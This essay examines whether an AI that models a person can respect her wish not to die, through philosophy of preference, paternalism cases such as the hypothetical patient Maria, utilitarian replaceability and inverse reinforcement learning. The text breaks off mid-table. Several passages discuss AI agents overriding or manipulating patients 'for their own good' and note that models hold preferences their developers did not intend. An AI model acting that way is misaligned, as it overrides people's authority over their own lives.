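# Whether an AI That Models Human Minds Can Respect the Wish Not to Die

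## What it means for a machine to respect the wish not to die

Most people want to go on living, and others often have to act on that wish for them. Doctors ask about it before a risky operation, and relatives try to reconstruct it when a patient can no longer speak. An AI system could add a new kind of evidence. If trained on someone's messages, purchases, medical records and past decisions, it could hold a model of that person, meaning a representation detailed enough to predict what they will say, choose or come to think. It might then predict a patient's answer to a question nobody has yet asked her. People also disagree about whether the system may act on that prediction, and much of this disagreement predates the technology.

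Respecting a wish means letting it affect what one does. To do this, a machine must predict the person, determine what the person wants, and let that change how it acts. A machine that does one of these well may still fail at the others.

### Predicting a choice and finding a wish

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has a short example of how prediction and wish come apart. Someone is about to drink a glass of bleach that he takes for water. An accurate model of him predicts that he will drink it. A system that took this forecast for his wish would hand him the glass, yet what he wants is water. The model holds what the system needs to work this out, because it represents both his thirst and his false belief. Yudkowsky's suggestion is to separate the two: keep what the man values, replace what he believes with what the system knows, and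 run the decision again. This time he reaches for water. (The step grew into a larger proposal, extrapolated volition, the wish a system would compute by adding knowledge and thought to its model of a person.)

The bleach case is easier than most wishes about death because the only problem is a single false belief, which a shouted warning would correct as well as any model. A patient who refuses an operation may also have a fact wrong, but she may be frightened, worn out, or acting on her religion too, and nothing in a predictive model marks which of these belong to her values and which are errors. Yudkowsky grants that an accurate model of human decisions would be messy, and that getting a coherent set of wants out of it is a separate hard problem.

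Taking people's words literally does not solve the problem either. In *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan (2026) point out that a friend sent for coffee will not come back with a sack of raw beans, even though nobody ruled that out. They also recall the Greek myth of Tithonus, whose lover asked that he never die but forgot to ask that he stay young, so he grew old without dying. "Keep me alive" leaves about as much unsaid. Schneier and Raghavan want to measure how far AI agents stray from what a reasonable person would take a request to mean, which they say no major benchmark does. That standard works for coffee because reasonable people mostly agree on what the request means. Reasonable people want different things from life support, so there the standard can rule out some absurd readings of a request but can't determine which of the others the person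 meant.

### Knowing a wish and caring about it

Rob Bensinger of MIRI argued in an essay called "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care" that we can't infer what a system will do from the fact that it knows what a person wants. He accepts that a machine clever enough to be dangerous is clever enough to understand "fulfil my values", but denies that it will therefore fulfil them. A system acts on the criteria its programmers gave it at the start, when they did not fully understand human values themselves. It may later learn exactly what they meant, but if its criteria give no weight to their intentions, it will treat that discovery as just another fact about the world. Telling the young system to adopt better values once it is wise enough doesn't help, because it needs some test for "better", and the same programmers have to write that test at the same early stage.

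A system "cares" about a wish, in the sense used here, if its choices aim at fulfilling it, whether or not it feels anything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defends the general thesis behind the argument, that intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal. MIRI has illustrated this with the example of people who know that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to children, and still use contraceptives.

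Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) distinguishes understanding human values from specifying them. Specifying them means having a function that people can openly consult about how good an outcome is, whereas a system that only understands them might lie or stay silent. Barnett argues that OpenAI's GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad nearly as well as an average person when asked, and that MIRI had expected specifying values to be hard. He does not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values. He also reads Bensinger's genie as caring a great deal about the objective it received, but not about the intention behind it.

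The dispute is partly about what "values" means. Barnett's evidence from conversations with GPT-4 is strong if values are what people report when asked, but much weaker if they are what people would arrive at after long, well-informed thought. A machine that judges outcomes as well as the average person may be able to predict that most people would dislike life on a ventilator, but not whether a particular patient would.

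The essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that understanding human values makes an AI more likely to care about them. Its reasoning is that today's systems grasp concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in their development, so those concepts can shape their motives, whereas natural selection could not aim human motives directly at reproductive success. In *Won’t AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares instead predict that AI will end up with strange and complicated desires of its own.

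Existing models provide a little evidence, but it does not clearly support either side. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports that language models have strong and stable preferences about how to spend their time, and that developers do not seem to have trained all of these on purpose. In a forced choice, the models preferred leisure questions to the real questions that people ask, a preference that a company selling help with tedious work is unlikely to have wanted. The paper calls many of these preferences neither aligned nor misaligned. Because they concern tasks, they provide almost no evidence about how a system would treat a patient, but they are a reason not to assume that a system is motivated by whatever its developers intended.

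### Stated, revealed and reflective preference

Much of the argument about AI and death depends on which sense of "want" a speaker has in mind. A stated preference is what a person says they want. A revealed preference is what their choices imply they want, given assumptions about how they choose. A reflective preference is what they would want if they were better informed and had thought carefully.

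What a person says he wants, what he does, and what he would choose with more knowledge and thought can all differ, even about how to spend an evening. Ben says he wants to spend his evenings practising the piano, but every night he watches videos on his phone until one in the morning. If he knew how much of his bad temper at work came from lack of sleep, and thought about it honestly for an hour, he would go to bed at ten. Someone who wanted to do Ben a favour could tune the piano, pay for faster internet or turn the lights off, and in each case could claim to be giving him what he wants.

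Philosophers tend to treat a preference as a state of mind rather than a pattern of behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006, revised 2022) describes it as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which an agent ranks one thing above another. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed dropping the mental part and defining preferences by choices alone. His approach was influential, but most economists have not gone that far. Daniel Hausman, in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare*, argues against defining preferences by choices, and also against defining a person's welfare by their preferences. Ben's case suggests why, since his nights with the phone might reflect what he values or a habit he wants to lose, and his choices are consistent with either.

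Reflection may not produce an answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes gaps in a person's preferences by whether and how they can be closed. Some gaps can close in only one way, because the person just lacked knowledge or had not thought about the question. Others could close in several ways, with nothing to determine which. Some will not close at all, as when a person cannot say whether she would rather lose one particular friend or two particular acquaintances. A model that always returns a single reflective preference would hide these differences, and open gaps seem common in decisions about when to stop fighting an illness.

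### Why the wish not to die is unusual

When a machine frustrates someone's wish, it can usually learn from the complaint. A man who wanted coffee and got tea complains, and he gets coffee the next time. When a machine frustrates someone's wish not to die, that person never experiences the frustration, and nobody can reverse the outcome. The person with the best standing to object is gone. Relatives can protest, but they are reporting someone else's wish. A system that learned only from complaints would therefore fail to recognize its worst errors.

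Keeping a patient alive against her wishes is easier to reverse than wrongly letting her die, but it still does harm. Doctors can withdraw a ventilator she never wanted, but by then she may have spent weeks on it, with a tube in her throat that made it hard to object.

How can an event be bad for someone who never feels it? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002, revised 2019) sets out the most widely accepted answer, comparativism, which measures what an event does to a person by comparing two whole lives. Let IV(S, W) be the value that a possible world W has for a person S, adding up the goods in S's life there and subtracting the evils. The value of an event E for S is then

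V(S, E) = IV(S, W with E) − IV(S, W without E),

where the world without E is the one most like ours in which E does not happen. Take a man who dies at 60 after a life with 100 units of good and 50 of evil, so that the first term is 50. Ten more years would have brought him 30 further units of good and 10 of evil, which makes the second term 70. His death has a value of −20, although no moment of his life contains the loss. Change the ten years to 10 units of good and 30 of evil, and the same death comes out at +20, which puts it in his interests. What he says about dying does not enter the sum, except so far as having his way is itself one of the goods. So the formula explains how death can harm, and it also offers a justification to anyone who would overrule him.

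It is tempting to say that a dead person's wishes have simply lapsed. *Desire and Satisfaction* discusses Tom, who wants to eat, loses the desire and goes to bed without eating. Most people would deny that his desire was a frustrated one. But Tom stopped wanting the meal before he missed it. Death ends the desire to live by bringing about the very thing the desire was against, and if that counted as a lapse, nobody could ever frustrate the wish not to die. (A machine that first talked someone out of wanting to live would come closer to Tom's case, which is one reason to watch its influence on the people it models.)

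The wish also depends on what counts as the same person surviving. On a view that ties a person to their psychological features, for instance, severe dementia can amount to death even though the mind and the living body remain.

Two people who say "I want to live" may want quite different things. The philosopher Bernard Williams distinguished conditional desires from categorical ones. A conditional desire is for something on the assumption that one will be alive. A. G. Gorman (2016) gives the examples of wanting to eat whenever one is hungry and wanting to go on wearing youthful clothes if one reaches one's nineties. Neither desire is a reason to stay alive. A categorical desire, such as wanting to finish a book or see a child grow up, does not depend on that assumption and does give a reason to stay alive. According to lecture notes from Pomona College, a wish to avoid pain can be met by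 a painless life or by death, so a person with only conditional desires would be nearly indifferent between living and dying. Williams's own example was Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek who has been 42 for about three hundred years. On his reading, she has run out of categorical desires, and she lets herself die.

Some philosophers go further and hold that death is bad because it thwarts categorical desires. Travis Timmerman (2015) rejects this in *Reconsidering Categorical Desire Views*, objecting, among other things, that the view implies it is not bad for someone to be left unresuscitated after a bad death. He prefers to say that death is bad because it deprives people of goods they would otherwise have had. His objections concern why death is bad, so Williams's distinction can still help anyone who must act on a person's wish to live, by prompting them to ask what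 the person wants to live for. A woman who wants to reach her daughter's wedding and a man who wants every possible day may both tell a doctor that they want to live, but need different things from the doctor a few months later.

### The case of Maria

A hypothetical patient illustrates these distinctions. Maria is 62 and has a progressive illness. She says she wants to live, but she has skipped her treatment for a year. An AI system that models her estimates a 90% chance that she would decline a ventilator if she were fully informed. She has told the system not to act on predictions about her.

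Maria's words, her conduct and the forecast seem to conflict, though less clearly than in Ben's case. She may have skipped treatment because it made her sick, or because she could not face the clinic, and still want very much to live. She could also want to live and still refuse a ventilator, if being on one would rule out what she wants to live for. The model's 90% forecast leaves a 10% chance that she would accept, and it concerns what she would choose if she were better informed, which nobody has observed. Her instruction about predictions is also a stated preference, though it is about how the system should treat her, not what medical care she wants.

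Four views differ on what the system should do about the ventilator and on when it may override her, that is, act against her stated wish about her own life.

- Follow what people say: the system should take Maria at her word that she wants to live, ask her about the ventilator while she can answer, and leave the forecast alone as she told it to.
- Infer what people want from what they choose: the year of skipped treatment is evidence of what she wants, and it may outweigh what she says.
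- Do what people would want on reflection: the system should act as a better-informed and more thoughtful Maria would ask it to, which on the model's odds means no ventilator.
- Override people for their own good: the system should do whatever is best for Maria even against her stated wish, whether that means prolonging a life she wants to end or ending one she wants to keep.

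## Doing what people say they want

The simplest way to treat wishes about death is to take people at their word. A competent person's current wish about their own life settles the matter, even if someone else could judge their interests better. If Maria hears what a ventilator involves and refuses it, nobody connects her to one. If she accepts it, the system does not overrule her, even if it has worked out that she would be better off dead. Following her stated wish does not require a model of her mind, so defenders of this approach have to explain why it should still hold once a machine can predict her well.

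### Whose decision it is

Daniel Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, describes Bob, who has had a stroke and needs a feeding tube to survive. Bob understands that the operation to insert it has small risks and large benefits, but he refuses it because he doesn't think it is worth the risk. Groll assumes everyone agrees that the doctor must not operate, though she may try to change Bob's mind.

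Groll distinguishes two ways the refusal can enter the doctor's reasoning. She might weigh it with everything else that bears on Bob's good, such as his survival and the value to him of running his own life. If it outweighs the rest, Groll calls it substantially decisive. Or she might treat it as an order that only Bob can give, and stop weighing his interests. Groll calls this structurally decisive, and thinks a competent patient like Bob has a right to have his refusal treated this way. Suppose the doctor tells Bob that she has decided against the operation because he opposes it. Bob gets what he asked for because he asked for it, but he can still complain that the decision wasn't hers to make.

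We should believe an expert's factual claim only as far as the evidence supports it. But an order can give someone a reason to obey even when the evidence shows that obeying will do no good. For example, a doctor can have a reason to obey Bob's refusal even if she knows no good will come of it. So an AI that understood Bob's interests better than he does would have no better claim than Bob to decide for him, even though we would have more reason to believe what it said about those interests.

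Groll does not think authority explains every case. He imagines Eleanor, a company owner who bans trans fats from the staff cafeteria purely for her employees' good, after they unanimously opposed the ban in a survey. Many people would say she acts wrongly, but it is less clear that employees have authority over a cafeteria menu. Groll prefers an account based on sound judgement. Anyone who wants to protect Bob whether or not he judges well must reject that account or set a low bar for soundness. Otherwise, a system confident in its own conclusions could decide that many of its patients' judgements are unsound.

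Authority over one's own life also supports refusals better than requests. Bob can order a surgeon to keep away from him, but that authority doesn't obviously entitle him to the surgeon's time, or to the last ventilator in the hospital. The wish not to die usually includes a demand that nobody kill you and a request that others help you survive. Bob's authority over his own life clearly supports the demand, but to support the request he needs some further claim on other people's help.

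### Why asking differs from predicting

If a model predicted every answer correctly, would a patient lose anything by not being asked? In an example from Groll, Ernest is in debt and badly wants his friend Sabina to help, but he hasn't got round to asking. Sabina pays down the debt without considering whether he would want her to. Ernest gets what he wants only by luck, and Sabina's attitude to him is still paternalistic.

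A predictive system is more like the doctor who announced her decision to Bob than like Sabina, because it has considered what the person wants. It treats a refusal as a fact about the patient that it can estimate, like her blood pressure. A forecast of a refusal isn't an order, because nobody has given one. Asking the patient also allows for replies that a yes-or-no forecast omits. She can ask questions of her own, say she needs a week, or tell the system that the matter is none of its business. Maria came close to that last reply when she told it not to act on predictions.

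Some people may not care about being consulted. In another version of the story, Ernest is too embarrassed to discuss his debts and wants Sabina to deal with them without thinking about his wishes. Patients who feel this way about their care can say so, and a system that then decides for them is following their instructions. But a system can't assume that patients feel this way just because its predictions are good.

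### Protection against abuse

Another argument for deference rests on distrust of anyone who claims to know what other people really want. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) advises people to act on their idea of a friend's deeper wishes only as far as the friend would readily agree. He argues that people are unreliable at working out such wishes and have evolved too strong a tendency to interfere with others "for their own good". If Fred, the character in his examples, has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Yudkowsky would not believe a politician who claimed to be following Fred's volition while Fred protested.

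Yudkowsky offers this as a rule for humans helping humans, not for AI, with exceptions such as parents and children. He then imagines giving Fred a genie that tries to explain why a wish is dangerous, but grants it anyway when Fred tells it to stop answering back and follow orders. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between "murder by genie bottle and murder by bullet". His complaint is about a genie that obeys, and he adds that humans and genies need different precautions.

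Both remarks make sense if Fred's word works as a veto rather than a command. His protest can stop others from doing things to him for his own good, but a powerful machine does not have to do whatever he says. The veto is enough to protect a person who wants to live from a system that has concluded she would be better off dead.

The veto still matters when a machine does the predicting, because humans will own and run the machine. It might predict people much better than their friends do, and it need not share the human taste for meddling. But if its prediction that someone would agree to die were a good enough reason to end her life, whoever controlled the machine could use that reason as they liked, having overruled the person best placed to contradict them. An outsider can check whether she said yes much more easily than whether the prediction is right.

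Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the AI company's Claude models should behave, generally prefers good judgement to strict rules. But it grants that clear rules make violations easier to identify, don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, and make a model harder to manipulate. It says rules make most sense where errors are very serious. Ending someone's life against their stated wishes fits that description.

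*Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper about AI that aims to support human flourishing, leaves open who has the standing to define flourishing. It lists individuals, communities, AI companies and democratic institutions as candidates. Deference gives that standing to the individual, at least for decisions about her own life. But someone who needs a patient's consent may still be tempted to cheat by talking her into giving it.

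### A limit or a quantity to maximise

"Respect people's wishes" can describe two very different machines. One tries to satisfy as many wishes as possible, counting strong ones for more. If s(i, a) is how far an action a satisfies the wishes of person i, and w(i) is the weight of those wishes, it chooses the action with the highest value of

Σ w(i) × s(i, a), summed over everyone.

The other machine treats a person's wish as a constraint. Before comparing any actions, it rules out those that would kill someone who wants to live, then chooses among the rest. John Tasioulas (2022) says in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* that the maximising approach has gained considerable influence in AI ethics, and he thinks it is open to serious objections.

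Suppose Anna's wish to live has a weight of 100. Twenty other people each have a wish with a weight of 6 that only her death can satisfy, some because they need her organs and others because they are waiting to inherit. Together their wishes come to 120, so the maximiser kills Anna. Doubling the weight of her wish would protect her from these twenty, but not from thirty-four people like them. The constrained machine never does the sum. (It may still have to choose which of two patients gets the only ventilator, since failing to save someone is not the same as killing them.)

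A maximiser could also kill Anna even if nobody wanted her dead. She is hard to please, and the rest of her life would satisfy wishes worth 150 in total. With the same resources, the machine could create a cheerful person with modest tastes, whose life would satisfy wishes worth 300. Replacing Anna with this person would raise the total.

Preference utilitarians, who hold that we should satisfy preferences as fully as possible, have argued about this kind of case for decades. Peter Singer was a preference utilitarian when he wrote *Practical Ethics*. Jeff McMahan's *Are animals – and persons – morally “replaceable”?* (2025) quotes Singer's view that killing a person who prefers to go on living is wrong "other things being equal". On this view, an act against someone's preference is wrong unless contrary preferences outweigh it, so in principle the preferences of Anna's twenty rivals could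 outweigh hers.

Singer does not accept that a person who wants to go on living is replaceable. The idea of replaceability comes from a defence of eating meat, which holds that a farmer who kills a happy pig makes up for the loss by breeding another. In *Taking Life*, Singer (2011) compares this to treating animals as receptacles for pleasure, so that breaking one doesn't matter if its contents can go into another. He thinks this may be roughly right for beings that are conscious but have no sense of themselves as existing over time. But he thinks someone who wants to finish her studies, have children or just go on living loses something by dying, and that the birth of another person is not enough to make up for it.

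The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that Singer's theory doesn't support this. He argued that if other people's preferences can outweigh a desire to live, so can new preferences created to take its place. Singer replies that there is no value in creating a desire just to satisfy it. We don't make ourselves thirsty because there is plenty of water. He suggests thinking of a new preference as a debit in a moral ledger, so that satisfying it only cancels the debit. The cheerful newcomer's 300 units would then not count in favor of replacing Anna.

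Singer admits that on this view every life would have slightly negative value overall, because everyone has some unsatisfied desires, and so it would have been better if none of us had been born. To avoid that conclusion, he adds a kind of value that does not depend on preferences, which might include love, knowledge and pleasure. He concedes that it isn't easy to know what to do when the two kinds of value conflict.

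McMahan argues that the repair fails. The idea of a debit suits conditional desires such as thirst, but if satisfying a categorical desire also only cancelled a debit, satisfying desires could never make a life worth living. The added value doesn't solve the problem either. If it can outweigh the unsatisfied desires in a new person's life, enough of it can also outweigh Anna's desire to live. If no amount of it can outweigh a frustrated desire, having children is wrong.

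Singer has since moved to hedonistic utilitarianism, which values pleasure instead of satisfied preferences, but McMahan thinks this makes no difference to whether people are replaceable. That depends on whether the theory counts the good of people who exist only because of the act being judged. A utilitarian could refuse to count it, but would then have no reason, apart from effects on others, to avoid creating someone whose life would be wholly miserable. Refusing would also not protect Anna, since the twenty people weighed against her already exist. Utilitarians often add that killing causes grief and fear, but this gives the least protection to people nobody would miss.

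McMahan concludes that the best protection is a constraint against killing people who have done nothing to make themselves liable to be killed. He thinks extreme conditions could override this constraint in principle, but he expects they never will in practice. That is reassuring about human doctors but less so about a system that could create people in very large numbers. Anyone building such a system would need to decide in advance whether large enough numbers could ever override the constraint.

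### The Kantian agent

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed AI agents that pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are. Such an agent has a reason to seek guidance before it acts. In *Humanity Compatible*, Ava Thomas Wright (2023) welcomes the proposal but objects to the view, which Russell favours, that people's objective is to satisfy preferences over their whole future lives. Wright gives the example of a patient who declines a treatment because he fears the pain, although he knows the treatment would serve his overall good.

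Wright argues that an agent built on Russell's view can only understand the refusal as a mistake. It might decide the patient "really" wants the treatment and force or manipulate him into having it. If he strongly objects to manipulation, it will at best treat him like a child refusing medicine. Wright would instead have the agent model people as autonomous in Kant's sense, able to act on moral reasons as well as on inclination. A Kantian agent would think the patient was being irrational and giving in to fear, but would not pretend that he had willed the treatment. It would first respect his refusal and then help him with his fear.

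Wright is describing a risk that no one has observed in a real system. A defender of Russell could reply that an uncertain agent would ask the patient before doing anything drastic. But the agent's reason to ask weakens as its uncertainty falls, so an agent with a very accurate model of the patient, the kind at issue here, would have the least reason to consult him. A Kantian agent's respect for a refusal does not depend on uncertainty about the patient, so that respect should persist as the model improves.

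### Mistakes, confusion and silence

The usual objection to taking people at their word is that they get facts wrong. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A wouldn't help him, but someone could tell him where the diamond is or let him look inside, instead of overruling him. Similarly, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) says a good assistant helps people make an informed choice and does not claim to know which option is best. It also says a person's values can take priority over their immediate requests, which a strict defender of deference would not accept. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) considers paternalism unjustified when the helper could have given the person the information needed to choose. When there is no time to explain, stopping someone long enough to warn them is soft paternalism,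 and it leaves the choice with them.

Informing people first does not help when they don't believe what they are told. Suppose a patient wants to live but refuses surgery because she is certain that her tumour will vanish by itself. Respecting her refusal may mean letting her die because of a false belief. The only way to avoid this is to judge her not competent to decide, but the more often a system judges that of people who disagree with it, the less their stated wishes affect what it does.

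Groll contrasts Bob with Carl, who needs the same operation but isn't competent to decide about it. Carl is confused about where he is, believes in a conspiracy involving his doctor, and doesn't grasp the risks and benefits. He insists that he does not want surgery. He has never been competent, so there is no advance directive to consult. Groll thinks no one is bound to obey Carl's refusal, but that it still matters as part of what is good for him. Forcing treatment on a man who resists it can do more harm than the treatment prevents, especially when it has to go on for months, as dialysis does. Having some say in his own life may also be good for Carl in itself. His surrogate could therefore do what he wants because he wants it, though perhaps not if he will die without the tube.

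When a person lacks capacity, what they say they want is evidence of what is good for them, and someone else has to weigh it. An AI system that assessed capacity itself could override any refusal by judging the patient confused, which is a reason to leave the assessment to someone else. Capacity also varies with the decision, so a patient who can't weigh up an operation may still be able to say who should visit her.

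When someone's statements contradict each other, it is natural to ask again. Yudkowsky describes a person who would not want a banana if he got one, but would complain indignantly if he didn't. If a young AI meets too much confusion like this, Yudkowsky wants it to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess. Anthropic likewise wants Claude to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and not to assume too much about what a user "really" wants. But a patient who can't breathe may die before anyone clears up what she meant.

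People who have never said what they want raise a similar difficulty. Bob's doctor can't justify operating on him in secret by pointing out that he never objected. She should ask him if he can answer. If he arrives unconscious and nobody knows his views, the sensible default is to keep him alive, since doctors can stop treatment later but cannot reverse a death. Groll suggests that presents between friends rest on tacit permission, which a friend can withdraw, and emergency treatment may rest on something similar. But that permission is a guess about what most people want, not something Bob has said. The default will also keep alive some people who would have refused treatment, until someone learns of their wishes and stops it.

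### What this means for Maria

Maria can still answer, so the system should ask her now whether she wants a ventilator. It should explain what the machine could do for her, what living on it would be like and how likely she would be to come off it. It should not tell her the 90% forecast unless she asks, since using the number to steer her would come close to acting on a prediction. Her answer should decide whether she gets a ventilator, whatever the model predicts. The year of skipped treatment is a good reason to ask her what went wrong, but it doesn't invalidate her answer.

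The case is harder if Maria stops breathing before anyone has asked her about a ventilator. She has said that she wants to live and that the system must not act on predictions about her, so the doctors should connect her to one. If the model's forecasts are accurate, about nine in ten patients with her forecast would have declined the ventilator if fully informed. Anyone who takes people at their word has to accept that outcome, and it is a strong reason to ask Maria early.

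## Inferring what people want from what they choose

Taking people at their word is only as reliable as their ability to say what they want. Economists have long distrusted that ability and preferred to watch what people do. Going to the gym three mornings a week is better evidence that someone values their health than saying so, because it takes money and sleep. When asked about their wishes, people may also give the answer they think is respectable, or may never have put the wish into words. People rarely say that they want to live, for example, but they show it by fitting smoke alarms and looking before they cross the road.

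An AI system can infer what people want from their choices, such as purchases, journeys and missed appointments, without asking them. When those choices conflict with what a person says, the system may rely on the choices instead. This approach respects the wish not to die only if choices are good evidence of what people want and the system can tell which choices are mistakes.

### Past choices and written instructions

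In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared the two kinds of evidence in an experiment that ran from February to April 2026. Their 267 American subjects each chose between two lotteries 13 times, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They then made 13 new choices, without knowing that the researchers would use these to score the agents. One copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 received a subject's first 13 choices, and another received the written instructions. Each subject's bonus came from a lottery that either an agent or the subject had picked, so subjects had a financial reason to choose carefully and write clearly.

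The agent with the past choices predicted 74% of the new ones, the agent with the instructions predicted 71%, and an agent with no information about the person predicted 65%. Two past choices were enough to match the instructions, as long as those choices weren't easy.

The problem seems to lie more in how people write instructions than in language itself. When Claude wrote instructions from the same 13 choices, an agent that followed them reached 73%, which was not significantly different from the result for the choices themselves. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, and the subjects' averaged 239.

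People varied widely around the average. Choices were the better guide for 46% of subjects and instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Choices had the biggest advantage among people whose decisions followed a pattern that the economist Maurice Allais described. Many people would take a certain $500,000 over a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. They would also take a 10% chance of $2.5 million over an 11% chance of $500,000. In both cases, the riskier option gives up one percentage point of the chance of winning anything for a 10% chance of the larger prize. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, rules out accepting that trade in one case and refusing it in the other.

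Ellis and Huang tested each subject for up to four patterns of this kind. Among people who showed none, they found no significant gap between the two agents. With each additional pattern, accuracy fell by 4.1 percentage points for the agent based on instructions but only 2.6 for the one based on choices. One possible reason is that people who show more of these patterns weigh more considerations than they can easily describe. Subjects were also poor judges of which agent suited them. Where one agent did better, only 56% had picked it, which is not significantly better than chance.

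An agent that sees both a person's choices and her instructions sometimes has to decide which to follow. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. So which one a system follows may depend partly on which company's model it runs on.

The researchers scored both agents against more choices, so the experiment shows which evidence predicts choices better, but not which better captures what people want. They acknowledge that when someone's words and actions differ, for instance because the person is impatient or wants to look good, the person's true preferences may be unclear.

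It also carries over poorly to one-time choices. The new lotteries closely resembled the old ones, the odds were printed on the screen, and the stakes were a few dollars. Most people who decide about a ventilator have never made a similar choice, and nobody can check the prediction against a dozen later ones. A patient can also say more than fits in 239 characters, since she can talk to a doctor for an hour and the doctor can ask what she meant. A three-point advantage with lotteries is therefore a weak reason to rely on her past choices instead of a conversation with her. The result for Claude's own instructions may be more useful, since a system could draft a description of what a patient seems to care about and ask her to correct it.

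### From behaviour to values

To infer a person's wishes about a ventilator from their choices about smoke alarms, a system needs some account of what the person was trying to achieve. Paul Samuelson's idea of defining preferences by choices gave economists a way to build one. It rests on a test of consistency called the weak axiom of revealed preference. Kops and Tsakas (2026) state in *Choice via AI* that, under this axiom, someone who chooses x when y is available must never choose y when x is available. For example, a patient who takes tablets when she could have had injections should not ask for injections the next time both are on offer. If her choices pass the test, an economist can describe her as following a ranking.

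Computer scientists call their version of the project inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and the machine learns to behave in ways that score well. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine infers the reward function from behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that the two fields arrived at similar mathematics independently.

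A system could instead copy what people do, but copying gives little guidance in situations nobody has faced before. Danish taxes on new cars have long been among the highest in the world, so economists had little history from which to predict the effect of a cut. They used the cars that drivers bought and traded under the high tax to estimate what drivers wanted, then simulated lower taxes. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

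The inference begins with a record of situations and choices. Call the person's situation the state s and what they do in it the action a. The system then proposes a reward function r(s, a), a number for how good it is for this person to do a in s. Since actions have consequences, it also works out the long-run value of each action:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ p(s′|s, a) × V(s′), summed over every possible next state s′.

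Here p(s′|s, a) is the probability that s′ comes next, V(s′) is the value of the best action available there, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives less weight to later rewards.

Next the system needs a rule that connects values to behaviour. A common one makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)):

P(a|s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′)), summed over every action a′ open to the person.

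P(a|s) is the probability that the person does a in s, and exp is the exponential function. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) calls β the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they pick the best action more reliably. The last step is to multiply the probabilities of all the observed choices under each candidate reward function, as *Showing versus Doing*, a paper on teaching by demonstration, describes. Bayes' rule then combines each product with how plausible the candidate was at the start to give the probability that it is the right one.

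Suppose Ben, who says he wants to practise the piano, stays up watching videos on three of four nights and goes to bed early on the other. The system considers two hypotheses. In the first, a night of videos is worth 2 to him and an early night is worth 1. The second swaps these values. With β = 1, the rule gives a 73% chance of videos on any night under the first hypothesis and 27% under the second. The probability of the four nights is then 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.105, if Ben prefers videos, and about 0.014 if he prefers sleep. A system that initially treated the two hypotheses as equally likely would now assign an 88% probability to the first.

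With β = 3, the same four nights would make it 99.8% confident. The choices alone can't determine β, because doubling β and halving all the values leaves every probability the same. Neither hypothesis covers the possibility that Ben would rather sleep but can't put the phone down. The rule allows for mistakes only as random slips, so a regular bad habit looks like something Ben wants.

### The price of a small risk

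Economists also use choices to put a dollar value on the wish not to die. Suppose a woman would pay at most $500 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death. Dividing $500 by 1/10,000 gives $5 million, which economists call the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people like her each paid $500, they would spend $5 million in total and could expect to prevent one death, though nobody would know whose. A government can use the figure to decide whether a safer road junction is worth building.

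The $5 million is a rate of exchange for small risks, like a price per gram. It does not mean that she would agree to die for $5 million, or for any other sum. Leaving aside what she could pass on to her children, we can value the rest of her life as it stands at 1 and death at 0, and assume that no amount of money could raise the value of her life above 1.25. Even an unlimited payment for running a 20% risk of death would then leave her with an 80% chance of a life worth at most 1.25, an expected value of at most 1, which she already has. For any larger risk, no payment is enough. Yet the same woman may accept a few hundred dollars to run a risk of 1 in 10,000, as many people do when they take slightly more dangerous jobs.

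How much people pay to reduce a risk also depends on how much money they have. If a cleaner can spare only $50 for the same reduction in risk, the calculation values her life at $500,000, but she may want to live just as much. The way the choice is presented can also affect the amount. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which people choosing between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while people who had already been given one wanted $7.12 to part with it. The value of a statistical life may shift in the same way, depending on whether someone is paying to remove a risk or being paid to accept it. A system that stored $5 million as the worth of the woman's life would let her die whenever saving her cost $6 million, though she has never made a choice that commits her to that.

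### When the same behaviour fits opposite wishes

Leo rides his motorcycle without a helmet. Suppose this makes his chance of dying on each ride 1 in 100,000 higher than riding with one. At least three different descriptions of Leo fit this behavior.

| Description of Leo | Pleasure of a bare head | Value of staying alive | Risk he acts on | Option he picks | Value of riding bareheaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
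| Rational, cares little about living | 1 | 50,000 | 1 in 100,000 | The better one | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Biased, cares greatly about living | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 2,000,000 | The better one | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Perverse, with the opposite values | −1 | −50,000 | 1 in 100,000 | The worse one | −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 |

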